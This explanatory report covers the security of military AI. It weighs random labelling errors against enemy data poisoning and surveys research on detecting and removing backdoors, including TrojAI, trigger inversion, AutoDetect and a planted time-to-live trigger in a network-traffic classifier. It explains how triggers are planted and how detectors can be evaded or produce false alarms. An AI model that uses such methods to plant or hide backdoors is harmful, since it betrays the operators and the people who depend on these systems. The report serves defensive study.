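This attack can make a card look worn out. A card that detects nine unrepairable errors in one memory bank, or 512 overall, can run out of spare rows and flag itself as defective. A technician following the usual procedure would return it to the manufacturer. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the researchers advise users to treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as an attack in progress. This is a sensible precaution on a shared card, although a failing memory chip could cause the same rise. The Next Web also reports that no software update can fix the weakness and that a complete solution needs new hardware.

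### What a fingerprint of the model file shows

Engineers can check whether a model file has changed by comparing its cryptographic hash with one taken earlier. A hash is a number, typically 256 bits long, that a program calculates from the whole file. The same file always gives the same hash. If one bit of the file changes, about half the bits of the hash change, and the chance that an accidental change leaves the hash the same is about one in 10⁷⁷. Cryptographers also design the calculation so that nobody can feasibly build a different file with the same hash.

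Suppose the army takes the truck detector's fingerprint on June 1 and checks the file on disk against it before every mission.

| What happens | When | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller plants a backdoor through the training data | March | Match |
| An intruder replaces the model file | September | Mismatch |
| A failing disk damages the model file | September | Mismatch |
| Rowhammer flips a bit in the copy in the GPU's memory | September | Match |
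| An intruder changes a hospital's location in the database | September | Match |

A match shows only that the file hasn't changed since June 1, so a detector that was poisoned before then would still pass. To catch the flipped bit, engineers would also have to fingerprint the copy in memory, which takes time while the system is in use.

A mismatch between a file's fingerprint and the recorded one is strong evidence that the file has changed, but it doesn't show who changed it or why. An engineer may have installed an approved update and forgotten to record the new fingerprint. If the army still has the original file, it can compare the two to look for a likely cause. One damaged block suggests a bad disk, while small changes to millions of numbers suggest that somebody has trained the model further. The army must also keep the recorded fingerprint somewhere safe, because an intruder who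 can replace both it and the file can make them match.

### A command network without logs

Investigators usually need a log of who changed what to tell a clerk's edit from an intruder's. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the US Army's information office, signed a memo about a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) that had no such log. NGC2 is a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

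BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) quotes Chiulli as writing, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance. Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as very high risk because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain "persistent undetectable access".

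The memo does not describe an actual intrusion, but without logs, the lack of a known intrusion is weak evidence that nobody got in. If a hospital's coordinates changed overnight in such a system, the cause could be a clerk's slip, a disloyal soldier or a foreign intruder with a stolen password. All three would leave the same new coordinates, and nobody could look up which account had entered them, so an innocent clerk could not prove their innocence.

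The prototype also ran applications from outside companies that the Army had not checked for security. Reviewers found 25 serious flaws in the code of one, and more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment in each of three others. A single flaw can be enough to let an intruder in, though not every flaw does. Collins (2025) reports in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that Chiulli also criticised a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

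Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argued that such flaws are unavoidable in sophisticated weapons. To obey the laws of war, an autonomous weapon would have to pick out the few facts that matter in a confusing scene. That would take enormously complex software, which would have more bugs, including some that let hackers in. He expected engineers to write separate search programs for each kind of situation. Today, much of the complexity lies instead in a model's trained parameters, which don't contain bugs of the same kind. But a model still needs ordinary software around it, and the Army's reviewers found the flaws in that software.

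The companies and the Army replied that the memo was out of date. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in an interview that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix, but that he thought one application still had some vulnerabilities (Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk,' US Army memo*). A security review is meant to find flaws in a prototype, so the memo is partly a sign that the process worked. However, a log added in October contains no record of what users did in August.

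The network has grown since then. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), it has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and the Army now scans the applications before adding them and while they are in use. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army tentatively plans to give the network to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, and that future tests will include a review of the network's vulnerabilities.

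During a recent test, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically cut it off from the rest, Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel told Axios. Investigators then had to work out whether someone had compromised it. A faulty update can make an application behave as strangely as an intruder can, so it made sense to isolate the application before anyone knew the cause.

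## Does it matter to the system whether an error is random or chosen by an enemy?

One wrong label in the training data does the same harm whether a tired labeller or an enemy agent put it there. The cause matters when there are many wrong labels, because a tired labeller's mistakes are scattered through the data, while an agent can put each one where it does the most damage.

### Labels flipped at random

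Suppose staff mislabel a random 20% of the vehicles in a training collection. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that a program can still learn the right rule if it gets more examples. Their program checks a list of candidate rules and picks the one that matches the most labels.

If 10,000 vehicles are all labelled correctly, the correct rule disagrees with none of the labels, and a rival rule that is wrong about 1,000 vehicles disagrees with 1,000. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, the correct rule disagrees with about 2,000. The rival disagrees with about 2,600, made up of 1,800 flipped labels among the 9,000 vehicles it gets right and 800 unflipped labels among the 1,000 it gets wrong. The gap shrinks from 1,000 to about 600, but chance alone would hardly ever close it.

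If each label is wrong with probability η, the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels. The rival, if it is wrong about a share ε of vehicles, disagrees with a share η + ε(1 − 2η). The noise multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2η. Chance variation in a measured share is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so the program needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples to tell the two rules apart.

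| Share of labels flipped | Gap, compared with perfect labels | Examples needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 49% | 2% | 2,500 times |

At 50% noise, the labels are random and a detector can't learn anything from them. The multiples show how the number of examples sufficient for learning grows with the noise, so a particular detector might need more or fewer.

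The proof assumes that every vehicle has the same chance of a wrong label and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The photographs must be genuine and typical of those the system will process, and the correct rule must be on the list. The program must also find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird showed can be extremely hard even for simple kinds of rule.

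### Labels chosen by an enemy

Kearns and Li published the matching result for a hostile labeller in the same period. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an adversary controls a fixed share of the examples, both pictures and labels. The adversary knows the correct rule and the learning program's inner state, and has unlimited computing power.

In a slightly simplified version of their proof, an army has 100,000 training images, 5,000 of them supplied by an enemy. Among the 95,000 honest images, 5,000 show a certain kind of truck, correctly labelled as military. The enemy's 5,000 show the same kind of truck, labelled as civilian. If these trucks were really civilian, an enemy could have produced exactly the same collection by adding 5,000 images labelled as military. The program can only guess which label is right, and if it guesses wrong it will mislabel 5,000 vehicles in every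 95,000, or 5.3%. Increasing the collection to ten million images in the same proportions would not help.

If the enemy controls a share β of the examples, the trick works on a kind of vehicle that makes up a share ε of the honest ones when β = (1 − β)ε, or ε = β/(1 − β). In the worst case, therefore, no program can guarantee an error below β/(1 − β). Kearns and Li express the same limit as a cap on the malicious share, which must stay below ε/(1 + ε) if a program is to keep its error below ε. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* restates that this limit holds for any number of examples. With 5% random flips, by contrast, about 23% more data makes up for the noise at any level of accuracy.

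This is a worst case because the enemy needs a kind of vehicle that is common enough but not too common, and the program must be unable to work out the right label from similar vehicles. The program can also limit the damage by guessing at random. If it tosses a coin each time it meets the disputed truck, it will be wrong about half the time, which lowers the error to about 2.6%. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes such a strategy, which tolerates nearly twice as much malicious noise for one class of rules.

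Kearns and Li also proved that a program can limit the damage by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. With enough data, it can keep its average error below any level more than four times the enemy's share of those examples. An enemy who controls 0.1% of them therefore can't push the average error much above 0.4%.

### One hundred wrong labels in 100,000

A low average error rate can still hide a serious error. Suppose a collection of 100,000 images has 100 wrong labels, and 120 of the images show one model of missile launcher.

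| | 100 random mistakes | 100 mistakes chosen by an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher images with a wrong label | None (89% chance), otherwise usually one | 100 of 120 |
| What the detector probably learns | The launcher is military | The launcher is a civilian truck |
| Extra mistakes in a test on 10,000 vehicles | Almost none | About 12 |

The random mistakes do about as much harm as losing 400 of the army's 100,000 images, according to Angluin and Laird's formula. The chosen mistakes could make the detector miss nearly every launcher of that model. Testers would be unlikely to notice 12 extra mistakes, because that is within the normal variation between tests.

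The example assumes the launcher looks different from other vehicles. If it resembled 5,000 correctly labelled military trucks, those labels would partly counteract the false ones.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) use a similar argument with coins in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*. If a collection contains d equally common kinds of example, an enemy who can corrupt a share η of the whole can corrupt a share of about dη of one kind by targeting only that kind. With 1,000 kinds of vehicle and 100 images of each, corrupting 0.1% of the labels is enough to mislabel every image of one kind.

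Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, if some available rule is always right, dη is roughly the lowest error rate a program can guarantee against an enemy who knows which input the program will face. Here η is the fraction of training examples the enemy corrupts, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available rules can label in every possible combination. When no rule is perfect, Chornomaz and colleagues found that the unavoidable extra error is about √(dη). If d is 10 and the enemy corrupts 0.1% of the examples, these formulas give about 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. These theorems describe worst cases, and a real detector could do much better.

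An enemy's access matters too. An enemy agent on the labelling staff may get a random batch of photographs each morning, while an intruder who has copied the whole collection can pick which ones to change. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two positions. If a practical program has to work for any mix of examples, choosing the photographs gives the intruder essentially no advantage over the agent. If the program only has to work for one known mix, there are learning problems where the advantage is arbitrarily large. But the paper builds those problems out of cryptography, so they are weak evidence about systems that recognise trucks.

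### A failure rate is an average over inputs

The same difference appears after training, when an enemy chooses the finished system's inputs. Suppose a detector fails on one vehicle in 100,000, always because of an odd arrangement of ladders and fuel cans on the roof. A test on 10,000 random vehicles has a 90% chance of including no such vehicle. If an enemy knows about the weakness and arranges ladders and cans that way on 50 trucks, the detector will miss all 50.

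The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often a system fails on inputs like those in the test. The bound doesn't apply when someone picks inputs because the system fails on them. Chornomaz and colleagues make the same point about training. Classical learning theory assumes that the training data and the test example are independent, but they no longer are once an adversary changes the data to target a particular example.

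A low failure rate makes a weakness harder to find by blind search, but perhaps not by much. An enemy with a stolen copy of the detector could test 100 computer-generated vehicles a second and would need about 17 minutes, on average, to find one that the detector misses. Without a copy, the enemy might have to drive trucks past real drones and guess from the reaction whether they were detected, which could take years.

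Some weaknesses have no measurable failure rate because the inputs that trigger them never occur naturally. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a 2015 experiment on neural networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people did. The networks also identified images that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with over 99.6% confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but a random sample of photographs still wouldn't contain images like these.

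### Ten systems or ten copies?

Armies rarely use only one detector. If ten detectors each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail on the same input is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If the ten detectors are identical copies of one model and receive the same image, they all fail together 1% of the time, in what engineers call a common-mode failure.

Even a small overlap in the systems' weaknesses matters. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a weakness shared by all ten, and the rest are independent, all ten will fail together on about one input in 1,000.

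Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argued that an important difference between people and autonomous weapons is that a software flaw is present in every weapon of the same type. One person's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. In Scharre's worst case, a whole fleet of autonomous weapons fires on its own side.

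Buying from different companies helps less than one might hope. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small language model choose between a true and a false answer to each question. The copies didn't always agree, because language models pick their words partly at random, but the correlation between their errors was 0.70. For N systems with correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent systems is

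N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for the ten copies. More copies would barely help, since the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions dealt with popular misconceptions, so the models may have shared more errors than usual.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of that correlation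 is probably due to bad luck rather than shared weakness, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong.

Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that half the questions are easy and every model gets them right, while on the other half each model is independently wrong half the time. Each model is then wrong on 25% of the questions. If their errors were independent across all the questions, two models would both be wrong on about 6%. Instead, both are wrong on 12.5%, although neither has influenced the other. For an army, joint failures on hazy pictures are less worrying than joint failures on clear ones, because a person can see the haze and be careful.

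### Accidents that are not random

Real accidental errors are often concentrated, as enemy errors are, although the discussion so far has treated them as scattered. When the contractor instructed staff to label any truck with a canvas cover as military, careful staff mislabelled every covered farm truck, which did nearly as much damage as an enemy agent could have done.

Angluin and Laird give a small example in which their own method fails because the error rate is uneven. There are two kinds of object, and both should be labeled "yes". The rare kind makes up 10% of the examples and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the common kind is mislabeled 48% of the time. Overall, 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is still under half. But the false rule "yes only for the common kind" disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, so the program chooses it, and more data makes that choice more likely.

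The mistakes don't have to be frequent overall. Suppose covered farm trucks are 1% of vehicles, and staff mislabel 60% of them and 2% of everything else. Fewer than 3% of all labels are then wrong, but the rule that best fits the labels still gets every covered farm truck wrong.

Accidental gaps in data can also cause errors in many models at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) considers a rare group that is missing from a shared dataset by chance. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 is a mobile clinic and a dataset has 10,000 random vehicles. The chance that it contains no clinic is 37%, in which case all ten models trained on it may fail on clinics. With ten separate datasets of that size, the chance that none contains a clinic is about one in 22,000. Training the same program ten times on the same data, with different random settings, helps only with errors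 that come from the settings, not with those caused by the missing clinics.

An enemy can find and use such a weakness without having planted it. Researchers call some of these weaknesses natural vulnerabilities.

### Should engineers treat both alike?

Scharre argues for treating enemies separately because everyone who runs a spacecraft or a nuclear power plant wants it to work safely, while a military system has opponents who want it to fail. Accidental errors don't adapt to repairs. If engineers add 1,000 correctly labelled farm trucks to the training data, the detector mostly stops misidentifying farm trucks, and its remaining errors don't become more frequent. An enemy whose ladders no longer fool the detector will try something else, and can save the new trick for the first night of a war, when every copy of the detector is in use.

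The argument for treating accidents and attacks alike is that a defence against the worst possible corruption also works against accidental corruption. Kearns and Li justified assuming an all-powerful adversary partly by pointing to accidents. They expected hardware faults and broken transmission equipment to corrupt data in unpredictable bursts, and saw little reason to assume that these errors would take a convenient form. Scharre also lists hacking, enemy manipulation, software errors and unexpected surroundings as possible causes of the same mass failure.

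Assuming the worst can lead to bad decisions, though. An army that knows 5% of its labels are wrong could conclude from the malicious-noise result that buying more photographs is pointless. If the mistakes are scattered, more photographs are what it needs. Engineers would first have to find out whether the mistakes are concentrated on particular vehicles, which matters more for the model than whether anyone made them deliberately.

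Intent matters much more for estimating risk. The Patriot clock error of 1991 was an accident, and there is no sign that Iraq knew about it. Suppose one battery in 20 had been running for more than 20 hours, long enough to lose a Scud. A missile fired at a random battery would have had a 5% chance of meeting one that couldn't track it. An enemy who knew about the clock error and could tell how long each battery had been running would have aimed at that battery every time. Regular restarts would have protected the crews in both cases.

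## Can inspection tell a planted backdoor from an accidental flaw?

Suppose an army discovers that its truck detector misses every truck with a yellow stripe on its roof. An enemy agent may have added the stripe to the training photographs. Or a delivery company may paint its roofs that way, so all the striped trucks in the photographs really were civilian. The army's engineers hope to find the right explanation by examining the model and, if the army still has them, the photographs.

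### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already in the data.

Defenders often look for poisoned examples by searching the data for outliers. This can work well when they know what normal data should look like. Adult heights, for instance, roughly follow a bell curve, so a recorded height of three metres must be a mistake. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and a strange one may be genuine.

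Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, and left the labels correct. A model trained on the altered collection became more likely to label other things as cats when the researchers added a hat to them. The hat worked as a trigger, but an inspector who noticed the cats in hats could reasonably conclude that their owners had dressed them up.

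In another example, the researchers planted nothing. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a small ball to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". The example is slightly unfair, because the picture does then contain a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a better one from earlier research, in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a model more likely to label them as deer. Nobody had tampered with the training pictures. The model had learned to associate antlers with deer, much as the other model had learned to associate hats with cats.

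### What defenders assume

In practice, defenders know something about their data and their enemies. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions and describe how each assumption can fail.

| What the defender assumes | How the defence works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pictures look different inside the model | It looks for a separate cluster in the numbers the model computes from each picture | The attacker designs pictures that stay in the main cluster |
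| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | It searches for a trigger of that form | The trigger is something else, such as a hat |
| Learning from poisoned pictures doesn't help with ordinary ones | It looks for pictures that don't help with the rest | The poisoned pictures have correct labels and do help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | It trains models on separate parts of the data, so that a few bad pictures can affect only some of them | Rare features matter too, so accuracy drops |

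Accidents can also satisfy these assumptions. If a contractor's staff label 3,000 covered farm trucks as military, those pictures may well form a separate cluster, and training on them won't help a model classify correctly labelled trucks. A defence designed to detect poisoned data would then flag the contractor's mistake in the same way as deliberate poisoning.

### Looking for the strongest feature

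Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let g(k) be the model's average score on examples with a certain feature when the training data contain exactly k other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if adding one more training picture that contains it noticeably changes the model's answers about such pictures. A rare dog breed can be a strong feature, while sky is a weak one. A backdoor trigger must be strong at some point as poisoned pictures are added, because a fairly small number of them is enough to make the model rely on it. If some other feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should pick out the planted one instead. Their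 method therefore looks for the weakness that an enemy could best exploit, whether it was planted or accidental.

They tested the method on eight attacks, using a standard set of small pictures and poisoning between 1.5% and 10% of them. Without a defence, the models' accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 11% and 76%. They then removed the most suspicious tenth of the training pictures (a fifth in one case) and retrained the models, which raised this accuracy to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about two or three percentage points.

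The removal of a photograph is weak evidence that it was poisoned. An attack that poisons 1.5% of 200,000 photographs affects 3,000 of them, but removing a tenth of the collection takes out 20,000. At least 17,000 of the removed photographs would be clean, even if the method caught every poisoned one.

The method also takes a great deal of computation. To measure the strength of the features, the researchers trained 100,000 models for each experiment, most of them on a random half of the pictures. One attack poisoned 5% of the pictures, and a random half still contained so many triggers that one more made no difference. The measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the researchers had to start again with smaller samples.

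### Comparing with clean data

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved that data poisoning that works well leaves a statistical trace, which a defender can find by comparing the suspect data with data known to be clean. They criticise the strongest-feature method because its guarantee depends on a problem that takes far too long to solve in practice.

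Their own test compares a model trained on the clean data with one trained on the suspect data. For each picture, each model gives a set of plausible labels large enough to include the correct one at least, say, 95% of the time. If nobody has poisoned the data and the two models' mistakes are independent, both sets will include the correct label at least 90% of the time (0.95²), so they should have no label in common for at most about 10% of pictures. When a trigger works, the two sets have no label in common, because the poisoned model's set contains only the attacker's label and the clean model's set leaves it out.

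In experiments on small pictures and traffic signs, the test's rates of missed triggers and false alarms were within about 1.2 percentage points of the best earlier method. Against a subtler attack that leaves all the labels correct, it missed 9% of cases, with 3% false alarms. But even when nobody had poisoned the training data, it flagged 9.8% of the small pictures that had a patch, so an odd appearance alone is sometimes enough to get a picture flagged.

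The army would probably get the same alarm from its contractor's mistake. A model trained on clean data would label a covered farm truck as civilian, one trained on the contractor's data would label it as military, and the two sets would have nothing in common. The test is useful because it can show that the contractor's data teach something different from the clean data, but it can't show whether the cause was a spy or bad instructions.

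### Scanning military photographs for patches

Liezenga and colleagues, who tested poisoning on pictures of military vehicles, also built AutoDetect, a tool that scans the training pictures rather than the model. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on everyday photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but makes larger errors on strange patterns. AutoDetect averages the error in each small square of a picture and flags the picture if the worst square's average is unusually high compared with clean pictures.

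The researchers measured how often each method gave a randomly chosen picture with a patch a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. AutoDetect reached 94% on the military vehicles and about 97% on two collections of everyday photographs. An earlier patch detector reached 90% on the military vehicles but only 63% and 73% on the everyday photographs. Several methods designed to find defects in factory products did little better than guessing.

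AutoDetect worked best on patches about as large as its squares, which were 25 pixels wide. On everyday photographs, its score fell to 53% for 15-pixel patches and 50% for 10-pixel patches. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model well enough to matter. But in their own attacks on the newer of two object detectors, with 30% of the pictures poisoned, the 10-pixel patch succeeded more often than any other size, at 39%. The wrong labels may have caused much of that success, so it isn't clear how serious this weakness is.

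AutoDetect also needs some pictures known to be clean, but 99 were enough for the military collection. A person could check that many in an hour. Because AutoDetect ignores labels, it would miss the farm trucks whether a spy or a tired employee had mislabelled them. It would probably also flag a photographer's logo or an unusual unit badge, even though nobody added these to deceive anyone.

### TrojAI's two methods

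An army that buys a finished model without its training pictures cannot scan them for signs of tampering. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors in finished models. Testers trained many models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams then submitted programs that had to judge whether previously unseen models contained backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods.

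In weight analysis, a program looks for unusual statistical patterns in the model's weights without running the model. It typically learns what to look for from a reference set of clean and poisoned models. The method is fast and works best on small models. In a large one, a backdoor changes the overall statistics too little to stand out. An army that has bought a single unusual model may also have no similar ones to compare it with.

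Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to a possible trigger. For the truck detector, a program could paste a random patch onto pictures of military trucks, measure how close the detector comes to answering "civilian truck", and repeatedly adjust the patch to bring it closer. If the program finds a small patch that works on nearly every truck, the model may have a backdoor. This takes much more computing power than weight analysis, but it was arguably the most successful method in the contest, especially as the models got larger.

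In one contest round with language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from poisoned ones whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, some of the same detectors did much worse, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers made only a small difference to detection.

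The detectors also tended to be specific to the round they were built for. Teams had to do significant work to adapt a method from images to language. Reese and colleagues call the security of today's largest language models an unsolved problem. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than using one team's alone.

### Clean models that looked poisoned

The TrojAI testers knew which models were clean, so they could study the false alarms. For each of the first 12 rounds, they took every team's best detector and labelled a clean model a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at least half of these detectors flagged it as backdoored. They suspected that ordinary data had given such models weaknesses that behaved like backdoors.

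Across all 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, were candidates. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds, including round 5 (36 of 252), and under 4% in the other three.

These models are only candidates, because a detector can misjudge a model for other reasons. In round 5, half of the candidates had been trained on the same collection of Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 collections in use. Models may learn bad shortcuts from those reviews, or the detectors may have had trouble with any model trained on them. In some rounds, candidates had also received more adversarial training, in which engineers try to make a model harder to fool by training it on inputs altered to mislead it. If that link is causal, protecting a model against attacks can make it look as if someone has attacked it. But neither pattern appeared in every round, and many models with the same settings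 caused few false alarms.

The testers then looked directly for accidental triggers by building small patches to make the round 11 models, both clean and poisoned, misread traffic signs. In the poisoned models, some of the most effective patches copied the effect of the planted trigger, and many of these looked like it. When the testers excluded them, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, and none of the remaining patches worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

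Reliability may therefore be a clue to intent, and Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different kind of weakness. But the testers had designed their triggers to be reliable. A real attacker might accept one that works half the time, particularly if many trucks will pass the detector. Round 11 was also an odd choice for this experiment. Only one of its 108 clean models was a candidate, so the testers compared poisoned models with clean ones that had caused hardly any confusion.

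In their list of lessons, Reese and colleagues write that the programme overcame the problem of false alarms from natural vulnerabilities. A few pages later, they list reliable ways of distinguishing natural vulnerabilities from backdoors as a subject for future research. The second statement fits the evidence better. They have even less evidence for language models. In their chapter on accidental backdoors in these models, they tested only planted ones and found that a poisoned model gave more weight to its trigger word than a clean model did. Nobody checked whether an accidental cue would have the same effect.

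### Most alarms would be false

Most of the truck detector's "military" labels were wrong in a region with few military vehicles, and backdoor alarms have the same problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose an army checks 1,000 models, ten of which have backdoors planted by enemies. If its detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, it will flag nine backdoored models and 99 clean ones.

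| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean models | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All models | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 108 models, but only nine of them, about 8%, have a backdoor. An officer who knows that the detector catches 90% of backdoors could easily assume that a flagged model is 90% likely to have one. The check is still worth doing, because it cuts the number of models engineers have to examine closely from 1,000 to 108 and misses only one model with a backdoor.

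A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Of the 108 flagged models, it would flag about eight backdoored ones and ten clean ones, so almost half of the models flagged twice would be backdoored. But the TrojAI candidates were clean models that several teams' detectors wrongly flagged. If 70 of the 99 false alarms come from models like these, and the second detector wrongly flags them too, the army will be left with about eight backdoored models and 73 clean ones, a ratio hardly better than before the second check.

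One backdoor in 100 models is also a guess, and possibly a high one, since there is no publicly confirmed case in a military system. If the rate were one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

The same arithmetic applies to photographs. In the AutoDetect tests, half the photographs had patches, but an army with 200,000 photographs might have only 300 poisoned ones. A scanner that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce 270 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

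### A soccer field on a military base

Some accidental weaknesses are easier to understand than an optimised patch. Reese and colleagues describe a model that sorts satellite photographs by type of facility. In its training pictures, soccer fields are common at schools but rare at military bases. The model may therefore label a base with a soccer field as a school. An enemy who discovered this could hide a base by building a soccer field on it.

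The testers suggest a way to look for such weaknesses. They take pictures of one type of facility and compare the model's error rates with and without a certain feature. If p and p′ are the two error rates, n and n′ the numbers of pictures, and p* the error rate for all of them together, then

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

gives the size of the difference compared with what chance would usually produce. Suppose a model mislabels 50 of 200 bases with a soccer field and 50 of 1,000 without one. The error rates are 25% and 5%, and z is about 9. Chance alone seldom produces a value above 2 or 3.

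The testers tried this on a model trained with a public collection of more than a million satellite images. They didn't have data on soccer fields, so they used the time, place and cloud cover of each image. For military facilities, the model's error rate between 8 and 9 in the morning differed sharply from its error rate at other times (a z-score of about 14 in magnitude). The model also made fewer mistakes on military facilities between 30 and 60 degrees east, a band that includes Iraq and most of Iran, than on those elsewhere (a z-score of about 15 in magnitude). The method assumes that these features are independent, but satellites may photograph some regions mostly at certain hours, so the effect of the morning could partly be an effect of place.

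An army could run the same calculation on trucks with and without a yellow stripe. It would get a large z either if the detection model had a backdoor or if all the striped trucks in training had belonged to a delivery company. The testers planned to check in later research whether models with high values cause more false alarms in backdoor detectors.

### A backdoor in a network guard

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026), Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and two universities show how inspection can lead to a repair. They studied a small neural network that classifies computer traffic as harmless or malicious. Its input includes "time to live", a number in each packet of data that limits how many network devices the packet can pass through. In the original data, the highest value in each record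 was between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the records and labelled them all harmless, including the malicious ones.

To find the backdoor, the researchers calculated how much each feature of a record contributed to the network's answer. This calculation is exact for the type of network they used, which computes its answer for any one record from a weighted sum of the features. They then grouped records with similar contributions. One group stood out because the network's answers depended heavily on time to live, which was 66 in every record. They deleted the connections that the network used for that feature in this group. They also repeated the experiment with a trigger made of two values, a maximum of 66 and a minimum of 61.

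| Malicious traffic that the network caught | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| One-value trigger absent | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| One-value trigger present | 5.2% | 90.9% |
| Two-value trigger absent | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Two-value trigger present | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The repair removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect without retraining. But the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, in a network with only about 10,500 weights. The method also needs data that contain the trigger, which an army that downloads a finished model may not have. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem in general, because defenders can't be sure that nothing is left.

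Høyheim and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a backdoor from a strong accidental correlation. An analyst has to decide, using knowledge of how networks behave. Here the analyst would know that a time to live of 66 is no reason to consider traffic harmless. That would show that the rule is wrong, but not whether someone planted it. If a laboratory had recorded its harmless traffic on one network and its attacks on another, the values could have differed by accident, and the model would have learned a similar rule. The same deletion would probably have fixed that model too.

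### What a recovered trigger can show

An inspector who has recovered a trigger can at least ask how likely ordinary data was to produce it. Some triggers are hard to explain as a coincidence, such as a combination of two exact numbers that never occurs in normal traffic, or a smiley sticker that makes a model label any picture as a bullfrog. The sticker was one of the triggers in a 2024 competition that Reese and colleagues describe.

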